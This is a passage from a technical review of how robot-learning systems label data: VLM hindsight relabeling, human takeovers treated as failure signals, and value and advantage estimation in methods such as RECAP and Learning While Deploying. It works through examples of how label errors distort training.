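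Developers now also use VLMs to rewrite the instructions in existing datasets. *MolmoAct2* (2026) gave a VLM sampled frames and the original instruction, and the rewriting raised the number of different instructions from 71,121 to 146,485. Some of the originals were useless, such as "Test run", but a meaningful original helps the VLM a lot. *InstructVLA* (2025) used GPT-4o to annotate robot episodes from three images each. On a sample of 100, the annotations scored 95.4 percent with the original instruction and 45.0 percent without it.

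The instruction helps because the robot carries it out in the episode. In a failed episode, the original instruction describes something that didn't happen, so relabeling failures is probably closer to the harder condition, labeling without the instruction. GPT-4o is an old model and was given only three images, so a current system should do better than 45 percent.

### What wrong descriptions teach the policy

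The most obvious mistake is naming the wrong object. In Sumers and colleagues' experiment, the VLM often named something in the background when the lifted object was hard to make out. If the agent is holding a plane and the label is "lift a car", the policy learns to lift planes when asked to lift a car.

A label can also name the right objects but get the spatial relation wrong. In an example from *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot left a path to reach a building, but the VLM labeled the motion "Move along the pathway toward the building". A policy trained on that label learns that it may leave a path it has been asked to follow.

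Sometimes the label describes what the robot seemed to be trying to do instead of what it achieved. Xu and colleagues show a failed attempt to put a wine bottle in a bowl, which the VLM relabeled "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl", and present this as a hallucination. A policy trained on such labels learns to make the gesture and stop, whether or not anything comes out of the bottle. *Physical Words* (2026) reports a similar mistake with a fixed vocabulary of small actions. Labels from a GPT model were 95 percent accurate on 500 examples, but the model sometimes labeled idle finger tapping as "click" when there was no button.

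"Move the object" is a poor label because it is true of almost any manipulation episode. A policy trained on many different movements with the same label learns to choose its movements from the image and ignore the instruction. Xu and colleagues' prompt specifies short, generic names, such as "bowl" for "akita_black_bowl_1". "Bowl" would be ambiguous in a scene with two bowls.

Finally, a label can leave out a step. Suppose a robot opens a drawer, takes out a spoon, closes the drawer and puts the spoon in a cup. The drawer is closed in both the first and last frames, so a labeler that sees only those two may write "put the spoon in the cup". A policy trained on that label may learn to open the drawer even when there is a spoon next to the cup. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that two frames can't show how the robot did a task. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026)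 has a VLM list the likely subtasks first and then divide the video among them, which should make a missing step easier to notice.

These mistakes can also affect the robot during deployment. Some policies write a description of what they are about to do and then act on it. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) found no benefit from this in simulation. The paper suggests that policies trained on inaccurate VLM descriptions write inaccurate descriptions, and then move less precisely.

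### CAST: useful labels that are often wrong

Glossop and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel recordings of robots driving indoors and outdoors. The model described each route and turned the descriptions into instructions. It then received the list of turns the robot had made and removed the instructions that contradicted those turns, which reduced the number of hindsight labels from 320,000 to 65,000.

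The team also created counterfactual labels, which are instructions the robot could have followed but didn't. For example, if a robot had turned right toward a hallway, Gemini might produce an instruction to go to a door on the left and the simple command "turn left". A small policy trained on such simple commands generated the next eight steps of movement.

Eleven people judged 440 of the labels. A label counted as correct only if it got the objects, the motion and the relation between them right. A counterfactual movement also had to avoid collisions. About 60 percent of the hindsight labels and 70 percent of the counterfactual labels passed. Yet the policy trained on both kinds succeeded in 68 of 135 real navigation attempts, compared with 23 for a policy trained only on the hindsight labels. These totals are sums over 27 tasks, and they give a larger gain than the 27 percent that Glossop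 and colleagues report.

One reason is that a label can fail this strict test and still be partly useful, for example if it has the right object and the right turn but the wrong relation between them. Another is that the counterfactual labels give the policy a reason to use the instruction at all. Glossop and colleagues express this as

*I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *o*) ≥ *H*(*c* | *o*) − *H*(*c* | *ℓ*, *o*).

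The left side is the information that the instruction *ℓ* gives about the action *a* beyond what the image *o* shows. On the right, *H* is the uncertainty about the simple command *c*, first without the instruction and then with it. If every recording at a junction shows a right turn, there is no uncertainty and the right side is zero. If left, right and straight are equally common and the instruction always determines which one follows, the right side is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If 30 percent of the instructions are instead paired with one of the two wrong commands, chosen at random, the right side falls to 0.40 bits. Even noisy labels can therefore make a policy less likely to ignore language.

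But the right-hand side would also be 1.58 bits if every "left" instruction came with a right turn and every "right" instruction with a left turn. The formula measures how consistently words and movements go together, not whether the words are true.

The experiments also don't measure the value of the hindsight labels, because both policies trained on them. The comparison shows only what the counterfactual labels added. Glossop and colleagues didn't train a policy on corrected labels either, so the effect of the errors on performance is unknown. The policy with counterfactual labels did worse on some tasks. It succeeded in one in five attempts at passing to the left and to the right of a pillar, while the policy without them succeeded in all five attempts at each. The tests don't show whether label errors caused the drop.

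### Evidence that hindsight labels help

Xu and colleagues tested hindsight labels more directly. Their real robot arm was trained on demonstrations of nine other tasks and initially never succeeded at putting the green container in the bowl. After 160 training attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent with GRPO alone. A person judged success at the original task in both cases, so the VLM's mistakes could affect only the extra training on relabeled attempts. They trained with each method only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In simulation, with four runs per method, relabeling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts.

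Further experiments show that the content of the labels matters. Giving the failed groups random rewards or paraphrasing the original instruction helped little. On a simulated task, "close the microwave", relabeling raised the policy's success rate from 0 to 94 percent. When the team shuffled the new instructions among the groups but kept the same videos and rewards, the success rate was 0. Learning was also slower without the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer.

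Replacing the VLM with one about an eighth of the size preserved most of the gain, so the method doesn't seem to need the best available labeler. However, the shuffling experiment made almost all the labels meaningless, and Xu and colleagues didn't test intermediate error rates, so their results don't show how many wrong labels the method can tolerate.

The benefit of relabeling also depends on the training method. Xu and colleagues adapted an older method that imitates the relabeled attempts. After 20 training steps, its success rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for their own method. Imitation worked well for DIAL, but DIAL's recordings were demonstrations by people. A weak policy's failures contain a lot of clumsy movement, which imitation would copy along with the useful part. A fleet that uses filtered imitation should probably test the effect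 of relabeled failures before adding them.

### What a verifier can fix

Suppose a fleet relabels 1,000 failed episodes and 600 of the new instructions are correct. If a verifier passes 90 percent of the correct instructions and 30 percent of the wrong ones, it keeps 540 correct and 120 wrong instructions, so 82 percent of the 660 it keeps are correct. It discards 280 wrong instructions and 60 correct ones.

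Suppose also that the labels name ten objects, with 54 of the remaining correct labels for each. The 120 wrong labels could be spread evenly over the ten names, or they could all confuse cups with mugs, with 60 cups labeled as mugs and 60 mugs labeled as cups.

| Labels kept | Errors spread evenly | Only cups and mugs confused |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 540 of 660 correct (82%) | 540 of 660 correct (82%) |
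| Labels naming the cup | 54 of 66 correct (82%) | 54 of 114 correct (47%) |
| Labels naming the mug | 54 of 66 correct (82%) | 54 of 114 correct (47%) |
| Labels naming any one of the others | 54 of 66 correct (82%) | 54 of 54 correct (100%) |

When the errors are spread evenly, the 12 episodes wrongly labeled "cup" show nine different objects, so cups are still by far the most common object with that label. If the errors are all between cups and mugs, 60 of the 114 episodes labeled "cup" show a mug. A policy that copies them will reach for the mug slightly more often than the cup, and collecting more episodes with the same errors won't help. The result would be worse if the verifier also confused cups with mugs, because it would pass more of the wrong labels.

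An ordinary test can miss this kind of damage. If each test scene contains a cup or a mug but not both, the policy can succeed without using the instruction. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) gave the wrong instruction to 30 percent of the demonstrations in several sets of simulated tasks and found a similar effect. The wrong labels seemed harmless in one set, where the policy could apparently infer the task from the scene. It succeeded 86.2 percent of the time with the wrong labels left in and 83.2 percent after software had filtered them.

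Holk and colleagues then kept the same scenes but asked for a different object. The success rate was 15.0 percent without filtering and 30.9 percent with it. The unfiltered policy grasped the object that usually went with the scene in 40.3 percent of attempts, compared with 14.3 percent for the filtered policy. A fleet operator can run a similar test by putting both objects in view and asking for each in turn.

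Their filter compares each episode's label with those of the most similar episodes and with the average episode for each task. It relies on most of the labels being right. In the cup and mug example, most episodes showing a cup are labeled "mug", so the filter might flag the correct labels instead.

When the filter finds a wrong label, correcting it may be better than discarding the episode. In one of Holk and colleagues' real-robot experiments, the policy succeeded in 73.8 percent of 80 attempts with the wrong labels left in, 78.8 percent after the team discarded the flagged episodes, and 90.0 percent after they corrected the labels. The success rate for placing objects improved most, from 40 percent with discarding to 65 percent with correction. The sample is small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the episodes were good demonstrations of how to move, and only their instructions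 were wrong.

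## Reading human interventions as failure labels

Some episodes already contain a human judgment when the robot uploads them, because an operator took over partway through. A training system can treat the takeover as evidence that the robot's last actions were bad, that the operator's actions were good, or that the episode would have failed without help. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and training systems differ in which ones they use.

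### Why people take over

An operator has to decide whether to take over from a robot before seeing how the attempt ends. *MILE* (2025), by Korkmaz and Biyik, models this decision and gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. In the model, the chance of a takeover depends on what the operator expects the robot to do next and how much effort taking over requires. A cautious operator may therefore take over from a robot that was about to slow down, and may do so constantly if taking over takes no effort.

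People also step in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) lists these reasons: distraction, errors too small to notice until they add up, and growing trust in an improving policy. In the paper's driving simulator, people sometimes saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover, and some then took over too late to prevent a crash. Other takeovers are unrelated to the robot's performance, such as when a customer needs to reach the shelf.

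In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks, over about 2,000 episodes, and scored every moment with a separately trained value function. The robot's current action was about as good at takeover as at other moments, but people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed.

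A simple predictor based on stalled progress caught 61 percent of the intervention moments in held-out recordings, but only 18 percent of the moments it flagged were real interventions. Random guessing at the observed intervention rate scored 8 percent on both measures. Stalled progress therefore explains some, but not most, of the timing of interventions.

The absence of a takeover is weak evidence of success. The operator may have been watching another robot, or may not have noticed that a cup was cracked. These episodes still need outcome labels, and people should review a sample of them.

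### Which actions to blame

The robot arms in RECAP receive 50 commands per second. Suppose an arm closes its gripper beside a cup instead of around it, and the operator takes over 1.5 seconds later. The arm carries out 75 more actions between the bad command and the takeover. A common rule labels a fixed number of actions before the takeover as failures.

| Actions blamed | Time covered | Which ones | Is the mistake among them? |
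|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0.1 s | 71 to 75 | No |
| Last 30 | 0.6 s | 46 to 75 | No |
| Last 75 | 1.5 s | 1 to 75 | No, it is one action too early |
| Last 100 | 2 s | −24 to 75 | Yes, with 24 earlier actions and 75 later ones |
| Last 150 | 3 s | −74 to 75 | Yes, with 74 earlier actions and 75 later ones |

The short windows miss the mistake, and they also penalize the recovery if the robot had detected the empty gripper and was backing up to try again. No single window length suits every takeover, because operators' reaction times vary. A delay of half a second leaves 25 actions between the mistake and the takeover, and a delay of 2.5 seconds leaves 125.

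Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method that penalizes the steps just before a takeover and favors steps not followed by one. They tried windows of 5 and 30 simulator steps. Penalizing all 30 steps worked poorly, as did treating every step outside the window as good, so they treated only steps more than 30 before a takeover as good. Even then, the trained policy crashed or left the road in every highway test, compared with 85 percent of tests for a policy that only copied the corrections. On a roundabout, EIL did slightly better than copying, failing in 30 percent of tests compared with 36 percent, so the harm depends on the task.

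Their own method, Zhu and colleagues' Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the person afterwards how late the takeover was. The four possible answers range from "a minor mistake" to "the car has already crashed". The method assumes that a person takes over at time *t* when

∑ *c*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) > *α*, summed over the steps from *t* − *w* to *t*,

where *c* is the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *w* is the number of past steps the person considers, and *α* is the person's tolerance, which the answer estimates. If one stretch of driving led to a takeover and another did not, the first must have the higher total cost, provided that the person was at least as tolerant while watching it. A network learns *c* from many such comparisons, so the data determine how to divide the blame within a stretch.

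This lowered the failure rate on the highway to 34 percent. The rate was 58 percent when the team replaced people's answers with the delay it had planned for each run, so asking people seems worthwhile. Recordings of unattended driving also helped, as the failure rate was 50 percent without them. The method made less difference at an intersection, where 40 percent of tests failed, compared with 45 percent for copying, and the share of completed turns was about the same.

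### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared each human action with the robot's action in the same situation. The person's action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. They then measured quality as

*n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*, *a*\*),

the number of steps to the goal after action *a*, divided by the number after the best action *a*\*. A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions averaged 3.16. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot was further from the goal when the person let go than when the person took hold.

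These figures may understate how well people performed. They compare people with a policy that learned one way of doing each task, so a person who grasps the object from the other side can score badly even with a workable plan. The participants also steered with a small 3D joystick that could not rotate the gripper. But all eight were familiar with remote control of robots, and a takeover starts from an awkward position that the operator did not choose, so it is plausible that corrections really are worse than demonstrations.

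Even a skillful correction can come too late to show a robot how to avoid its original error. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path and heads for a tree. If a person takes over just before the collision, the recording shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. To measure the effect of delay, they trained a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of corrections from an expert program. The average reward was 4,165 when the program intervened early, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

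### Three ways to train on a takeover

#### Copy the corrections

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) is the oldest of the three conventions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a driver take the wheel whenever the driver considered the situation unsafe. They recorded only the driver's actions during these recoveries, added them to the earlier demonstrations and trained the policy to copy them all. The method needs no blame window because it ignores what the policy did before the takeover. It does need good corrections that start promptly, and Kelly and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

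The name "HG-DAgger" now covers other training methods too. The version in *SOP* also trains on the robots' own recordings, and the version that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline trains on successful episodes collected online. If rescued episodes count as successful, a policy trained on those episodes copies the mistake along with the rescue. A result reported for "HG-DAgger" therefore doesn't show which actions the policy copied.

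#### Mark every correction as positive

RECAP counts every correction as positive, so it needs no blame window, and its value function only has to label the robot's own actions. Amin and colleagues call counting every correction as positive reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. Real corrections vary in quality, so the team uses them mainly to fix large mistakes and leaves speed and finer details to autonomous practice.

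If RECAP's operators performed like the participants in the *Q-OIL* study, 30 to 48 percent of the corrections marked positive would be no better than what the robot was doing. The share could be much lower with better controls. RECAP can also work without marking corrections positive. Its T-shirt experiment used no corrections and exceeded a 90 percent success rate after one round, whereas each round of box assembly combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 in which an operator could step in.

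#### Treat corrections as ordinary data

Learning While Deploying, AgiBot's 16-robot system, stores the person's actions in the same form as the robot's. The episode's final outcome supplies the reward for both. The system doesn't assume that a human correction is good, and the value function can rate a clumsy one below the robot's usual behavior.

The final outcome is often minutes away, so the system has to carry that result back to earlier actions. To train its estimate of an action's value, it looks a certain distance ahead and uses its own estimate for everything after that. Wang and colleagues looked ahead 300 actions, or about ten seconds, when training on stored recordings of long tasks. During online training they looked ahead only 30 actions, or one second, because looking further worked less well. A possible reason, they suggest, is that a longer stretch is more likely to begin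 under the robot's control and end under a person's, so it doesn't accurately describe the behavior of either. The value function had also already learned from the stored recordings, so looking far ahead was less necessary.

#### What the comparisons show

The published scores don't show which convention is best. In *SOP*, HG-DAgger beat RECAP, with success rates of 94 to 98 percent on three groups of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two tied at an average score of 0.85, and Learning While Deploying reached 0.95. But the RECAP baseline in that comparison learned from autonomous attempts, so its score is weak evidence about marking corrections as positive. The methods also train the policy differently, and neither experiment varied only the treatment of corrections.

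Simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how skilled the operators are. HG-DAgger was competitive with the reinforcement learning methods when the simulated expert was flawless, but it fell behind as the expert's success rate dropped.

### Credit for rescued episodes

Suppose a cup has slipped to the tips of the gripper. The robot would recover on its own 20 percent of the time, but people who take over rescue 90 percent of these episodes. If someone always takes over and every rescue is labeled a success, the value function learns to predict a 90 percent chance of success from this state.

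This also hides the mistake that caused the slip. If episodes with a firm grip succeed 95 percent of the time, the slip lowers an unattended robot's success rate by 75 percentage points. In the supervised recordings it appears to lower the rate by only 5 points, so training does little to discourage it.

In practice people take over only some of the time. Suppose they take over in 60 of 100 such episodes, and the robot alone would have saved 20 of the 100. If people choose the 60 at random, about 12 of the 20 recoverable episodes will be among them, but if they are good at spotting hopeless cases, the number might be only 5.

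| Label for the 60 episodes with a takeover | Estimated success, takeovers at random | Estimated success, takeovers in the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| The final outcome, including rescues | 62% | 69% |
| Failure | 8% | 15% |
| None (left out) | 20% | 38% |
| What the robot would achieve alone | 20% | 20% |

Leaving out episodes with takeovers gives an accurate success rate only if people take over at random, which they rarely do. Counting every takeover as a failure underestimates the success rate, but that is the safer error for a robot that will work unattended. Operators could get a better estimate by letting the robot continue in a random sample of harmless situations where a person would otherwise take over, and recording what happens. At a minimum, they should store "completed with help" separately from "completed alone" so that they can change the labeling rule later.

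The high estimate is a fair prediction for a fleet that will keep the same operators. It may also be a fair estimate of what the robot could achieve after learning the rescue, if the robot has the information it needs. Kelly and colleagues point out that a person has many sources of information that the policy lacks. An operator who can see behind the gripper, for example, may perform a rescue that the policy can't learn from its own cameras.

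Shorter targets slow the spread of this credit but don't stop it. Learning While Deploying estimates the value of each situation from the actions recorded there, including the person's. A successful rescue therefore raises the estimated value of the moment of takeover, then of the second before it, and eventually of the mistake.

Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated a similar leak with a bonus. Their method gives each human action a small extra reward *b*, which encourages the robot to explore what people did without forcing it to copy them. With a single value function, the bonus spread back to the actions that had led to the takeover, so the robot earned credit for getting into trouble. In simulated manipulation, success fell as they increased the bonus. Their remedy is to train two value functions toward different targets:

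*Q*(task) → *r* + *γ* *Q*(task, next step)

*Q*(bonus) → *r* + *b* + *γ* *Q*(task, next step)

Here *r* is the task reward and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The policy learns from the second function, but the bonus can't raise the values of earlier steps, because both functions use the first to estimate future reward. That estimate also assumes that the current policy, not the person, chooses the next action, so in principle a rescue raises earlier values only as far as the policy has learned to perform it. The weakness is that if people always take over, the recordings never show what the robot's own next action would have led to.

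On two real two-armed tasks, the method outperformed one that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 tests, compared with none for the other method, and poured coffee beans in 7 of 10 tests, compared with 3. Training on the bottle task took 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for the other method.

### Disengagements in driving

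Self-driving companies have counted interventions for longer than most robot fleet operators have. California's earlier rules required companies testing there to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Their yearly reports gave the date of each disengagement, its cause, who or what initiated it and the type of road.

The second condition requires judgment, which is one reason disengagement counts from different companies are hard to compare. One company may tell its drivers to take over near every double-parked van, while another tells them to wait. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will also record fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests the same software downtown. Within a company, drivers differ in how cautious they are and how much they trust the software, just as supervisors of robot arms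 do. A falling count may mean that the software improved, the routes became easier or the drivers became less cautious.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since adopted new regulations for light and heavy autonomous vehicles, on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the expanded reporting covers system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled. Disengagements are not listed separately, though some would presumably count as system failures. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some provisions took effect at once and others will follow in stages, so companies need to check the regulation for which reports are due and when. Inside Global Tech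 notes that the new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

Software can detect hard braking and immobilized vehicles from vehicle data, so an advantage of these labels is that they do not depend on a driver's decision. But they miss near-collisions that an alert driver prevented. A company that trains on its own disengagements should therefore record both these events and the disengagements, along with the driver's identity and stated reason. It should also compare drivers on the same routes before attributing a difference in counts to the software.

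## Turning outcome labels into values and advantages

A policy trains on individual actions, but an outcome label covers a whole attempt. At RECAP's 50 commands per second, an espresso that takes the full 200 seconds allowed involves 10,000 actions. RECAP and Learning While Deploying both use a value function to work out which actions helped, but they train and use it differently.

### RECAP step by step

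Amin and colleagues turn the outcome label into a judgment on each action in five steps.

1. Every step before the last earns a reward of −1. A success adds nothing at the end, and a failure adds a large penalty, −*C*. The return at any moment is the sum of the rewards from then on. If *C* is 1,000, a moment 600 steps before the end has a return of −600 in a successful episode and −1,600 in a failed one.
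2. The value function learns to predict the return from the robot's observations and the instruction. The software scales each task's returns to between −1 and 0 and sorts them into 201 bins. The value function assigns a probability to each bin, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the observed return. The value *V* is the probability-weighted average of the bins.
3. The advantage compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps (one second) later: *A*ₜ = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊₄₉) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊₅₀) − *V*(*o*ₜ).
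4. A threshold, set separately for each task, divides the advantages into positive and negative. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40 percent of the robots' own data in each round counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 percent.
5. The policy trains on the recordings with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. The software leaves the text out 30 percent of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it.

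For example, if the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 900 to 820 within that second, the advantage is −50 − 820 + 900 = 30.

The threshold makes the positive label relative, so about 40 percent of the data gets it even in a round where the robots did badly.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

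| Task | Episodes per round | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous | 2 | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 autonomous, 360 with interventions | 2 | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |
| Espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | 1 | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Diverse laundry | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections (total) | Not stated | Throughput more than doubled, success below 90% |
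| T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 autonomous | 2 | 97% success |

The failure rate fell by about half for espresso and diverse laundry. The paper's appendix describes some of the data differently. It calls the 600 box episodes demonstrations, and for the collar experiment it lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections.

Amin and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement learning methods on the same data for T-shirts and shorts. Both gave much lower throughput than RECAP, so how the policy uses the advantages matters too. People judged the outcomes, so these results don't measure how well RECAP tolerates an auto-labeler's mistakes.

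### How Learning While Deploying differs

Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. They discount the reward by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so at 30 steps per second a success three minutes away is worth about 0.58. The discounting favors policies that finish sooner.

The system trains a critic, *Q*, and a value function together. The critic scores a one-second stretch of actions in a given situation. The value function takes only the situation as input and predicts the distribution of the critic's scores for the actions recorded there. Like RECAP's distribution, this one has 201 bins, but it describes how good the recorded actions are rather than how the episode might end.

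The critic's training target is

*y* = *r* + *γ*³⁰ × (the *τ*-quantile of the value distribution one second later),

where *r* is the reward during that second and *γ* is the discount factor. The *τ*-quantile is the score that a share *τ* of the recorded actions do not exceed. With *τ* = 0.9, the target assumes that the robot will continue with one of the better actions in the recordings. This is optimistic, but it never assumes an action better than any recorded one.

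The system is less optimistic where the distribution is spread out:

*τ* = *τ*(base) − 0.3*H*.

*H* measures the spread, from 0 when all the probability is in one bin to 1 when every bin is equally likely. The base is 0.6 for training on stored recordings and 0.9 for online training, and the software keeps *τ* within fixed limits. As a further precaution, the critic's two output heads estimate the score separately, and the system uses the lower estimate.

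RECAP attaches labels to recorded actions, but Learning While Deploying uses the critic to change the actions. It calculates how a small change to an action would affect the critic's score, then trains the policy toward higher scores while keeping it close to the original imitation policy. An error in the critic can therefore push the policy toward an action that no robot has tried.

#### Results on 16 robots

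Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots. Four hours of online training produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings. The average score was 0.76 for the imitation policy, 0.88 after training on stored recordings, and 0.95 after online training. The paper calls this average a success rate, but it combines the rate of complete success on the four grocery tasks with scores on the four long tasks that give full, half or no credit for each part of the job. On the long tasks alone, the final policy scored 0.91.

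They also replaced the value distribution with a method that estimates a single optimistic number.

| Value learning | Grocery, stored data | Grocery, online | Long tasks, stored data | Long tasks, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Distribution | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The largest gain is 13 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 16.7 percent. In a second test, which used stored recordings and a fixed *τ* of 0.52, the distribution method averaged 0.84 over all eight tasks, the same as the single-number method. Adjusting *τ* to the spread raised the average to 0.88, although three tasks got slightly worse. At least with stored data, the distribution may help mainly by showing when to be less optimistic.

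### When the failing action looks better

Suppose a robot can place a cup in two ways, A and B, and has 200 steps left in either case. A failure costs 1,000, as in RECAP's reward. Action A always fails, perhaps because it leaves the cup on the edge of the shelf, but the success detector accepts 80 percent of these failures. Action B succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the detector labels it correctly. The average returns are

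A: 0.8 × (−200) + 0.2 × (−1,200) = −400

B: 0.7 × (−200) + 0.3 × (−1,200) = −500

If both actions are equally common, the value just before the choice is −450.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0% | 70% |
| Labeled success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Advantage from the labels | +50 | −50 |
| Advantage from the true outcomes | −350 | +350 |

With a threshold of zero, action A, which always fails, is positive, and the action that usually works is negative. Setting the threshold so that 40 percent of the actions are positive doesn't help, because those 40 percent would all be A.

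A larger failure penalty would favor the failing action even more, because the gap between the two returns is *C* × (0.8 − 0.7) and doubling the penalty doubles it. If the next policy chooses A 80 percent of the time, the true success rate falls from 35 to 14 percent while the labeled success rate rises from 75 to 78 percent.

The detector's errors favor A. If it accepted 80 percent of the failures after either action, 94 percent of B's episodes would count as successes, and B's average return would be −260. B would then have the positive advantage, even though more labels would be wrong.

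Learning While Deploying would make the same mistake. If we ignore the discount, its critic would learn a score of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. During training on stored recordings, the spread between the two scores lowers *τ* only from 0.6 to about 0.55. Any *τ* above 0.5 selects 0.8 as the value of the situation, and the critic then passes that value back to the actions that led there. The true value is 0.7 if the robot always chooses B and 0.35 if it keeps choosing each action half the time.

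The number of wrong labels doesn't show how much they change the advantages. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) gives an example from language-agent training that compared several attempts at each task. One wrong label changed the advantages for its task by an average of 0.82, while eight wrong labels on another task changed nothing. Those eight labels were all the same, so the advantages were zero with either the wrong labels or the correct ones. In GRPO, wrongly labeling one of eight failed attempts a success would give that attempt an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven about −0.4.

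### Errors that arise even with correct labels

#### Too little data

A value function can be badly wrong about situations that are rare in its training data. *ROVE* (2026) compared two critics on a humanoid robot erasing handwriting from a board. The critic trained without recordings of people overestimated the value of a half-erased board. Adding those recordings, which included recoveries from near-failures, lowered the estimates. In an example from *SeeQ* (2026), a small task-specific critic gave its highest value about 0.7 seconds before the robot dropped an object, even though the actions it was scoring included the drop. Critics built on a pretrained VLM avoided this mistake in that episode.

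Taking the lower of two critics' estimates helps when limited data makes one of them too high by chance. This helps less in Learning While Deploying than it would with separate models, because both critic heads use the same backbone and may share its errors. *STEAM* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines several separate models to get a cautious estimate, which requires training and running all of them.

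#### Memorized episodes

In RECAP, the value function labels the same episodes that it trained on. If it has memorized an episode, it predicts each return exactly, so *V*(*o*ₜ) equals the sum of the next 50 rewards plus *V*(*o*ₜ₊₅₀). Every advantage is then zero, whether the action was good or bad. In practice, small prediction errors remain, and the threshold turns them into labels.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, worked with a robot arm that moves a chess king between named squares. Their large value function memorized its training episodes and produced uninformative labels, so they switched to a smaller one and trained it for one pass through the data.

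Cross-fitting also addresses the problem. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) divided the episodes into five parts and predicted the values in each part with a model trained on the other four. They also smoothed the predictions over time to remove rapid fluctuations. In one recording, the original value function's prediction rose before the gripper closed on the object, while the cross-fitted prediction rose mainly during the grasp.

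The two changes together raised RECAP's success rate from 76.5 to 79.4 percent over 1,400 simulated trials. On the real task of plugging in a network cable, the improved version succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 for the original. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed. HG-DAgger, which needs no value function, beat both versions in simulation with a success rate of 82.1 percent.

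Cross-fitting made no measurable difference on the chess task, perhaps because the smaller value function had already reduced memorization. None of the versions that Kripner and Straka tried measurably beat copying demonstrations, and marking every action with its episode's outcome worked as well as RECAP-style advantages. The simulator supplied correct outcomes, so label errors can't explain the result. But the team left out RECAP's advantage-conditioned pretraining and human corrections, and it trained only once with each setting.

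#### Averages over people and older policies

RECAP's value function learns the average return across everyone who contributed recordings. Good human recordings, like rescued episodes, can therefore make an awkward situation look safer than it is for the current policy.

Amin and colleagues accept this bias because they found the method simple and highly reliable. Each round adds recordings from the latest policy, which moves the average toward that policy's behavior. Learning While Deploying instead bases its targets on the better recorded actions, so clumsy attempts by older policies count for less. But if the better actions came from people, the value may still reflect skills that the policy doesn't have.

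#### Optimism that spreads backward

Learning While Deploying trains each estimate partly on the estimate for one second later, so an overestimate near the end of a task can spread to the beginning. A three-minute task has 180 of these one-second steps, and an upward error of 0.002 at each would make the first estimate about 0.28 too high, even after discounting. Using a lower quantile where the distribution is spread out reduces these errors, as does taking the lower of the two critics' estimates. RECAP avoids this kind of error because it trains its value function on observed returns.

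#### Small errors near a threshold

A threshold can give opposite labels to two actions with almost equal advantages. Suppose the errors in the estimated advantages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 steps. An action whose true advantage is 5 steps above the threshold would get the negative label 31 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for an action 30 steps above it.

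*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which is not about robots, found a similar pattern in how a critic ranked possible actions. The critic was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, when the difference in value was in the lower half, and 71 percent of the time when it was in the top quarter.

Smoothing the values makes labels flip less often. A fleet could also leave actions near the threshold unlabeled. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a change to RECAP in which actions above the threshold get the positive text and the others get no text, so the policy never learns to associate a good action with "negative". That policy trains only on successful episodes, so it can't use the good parts of failed ones.

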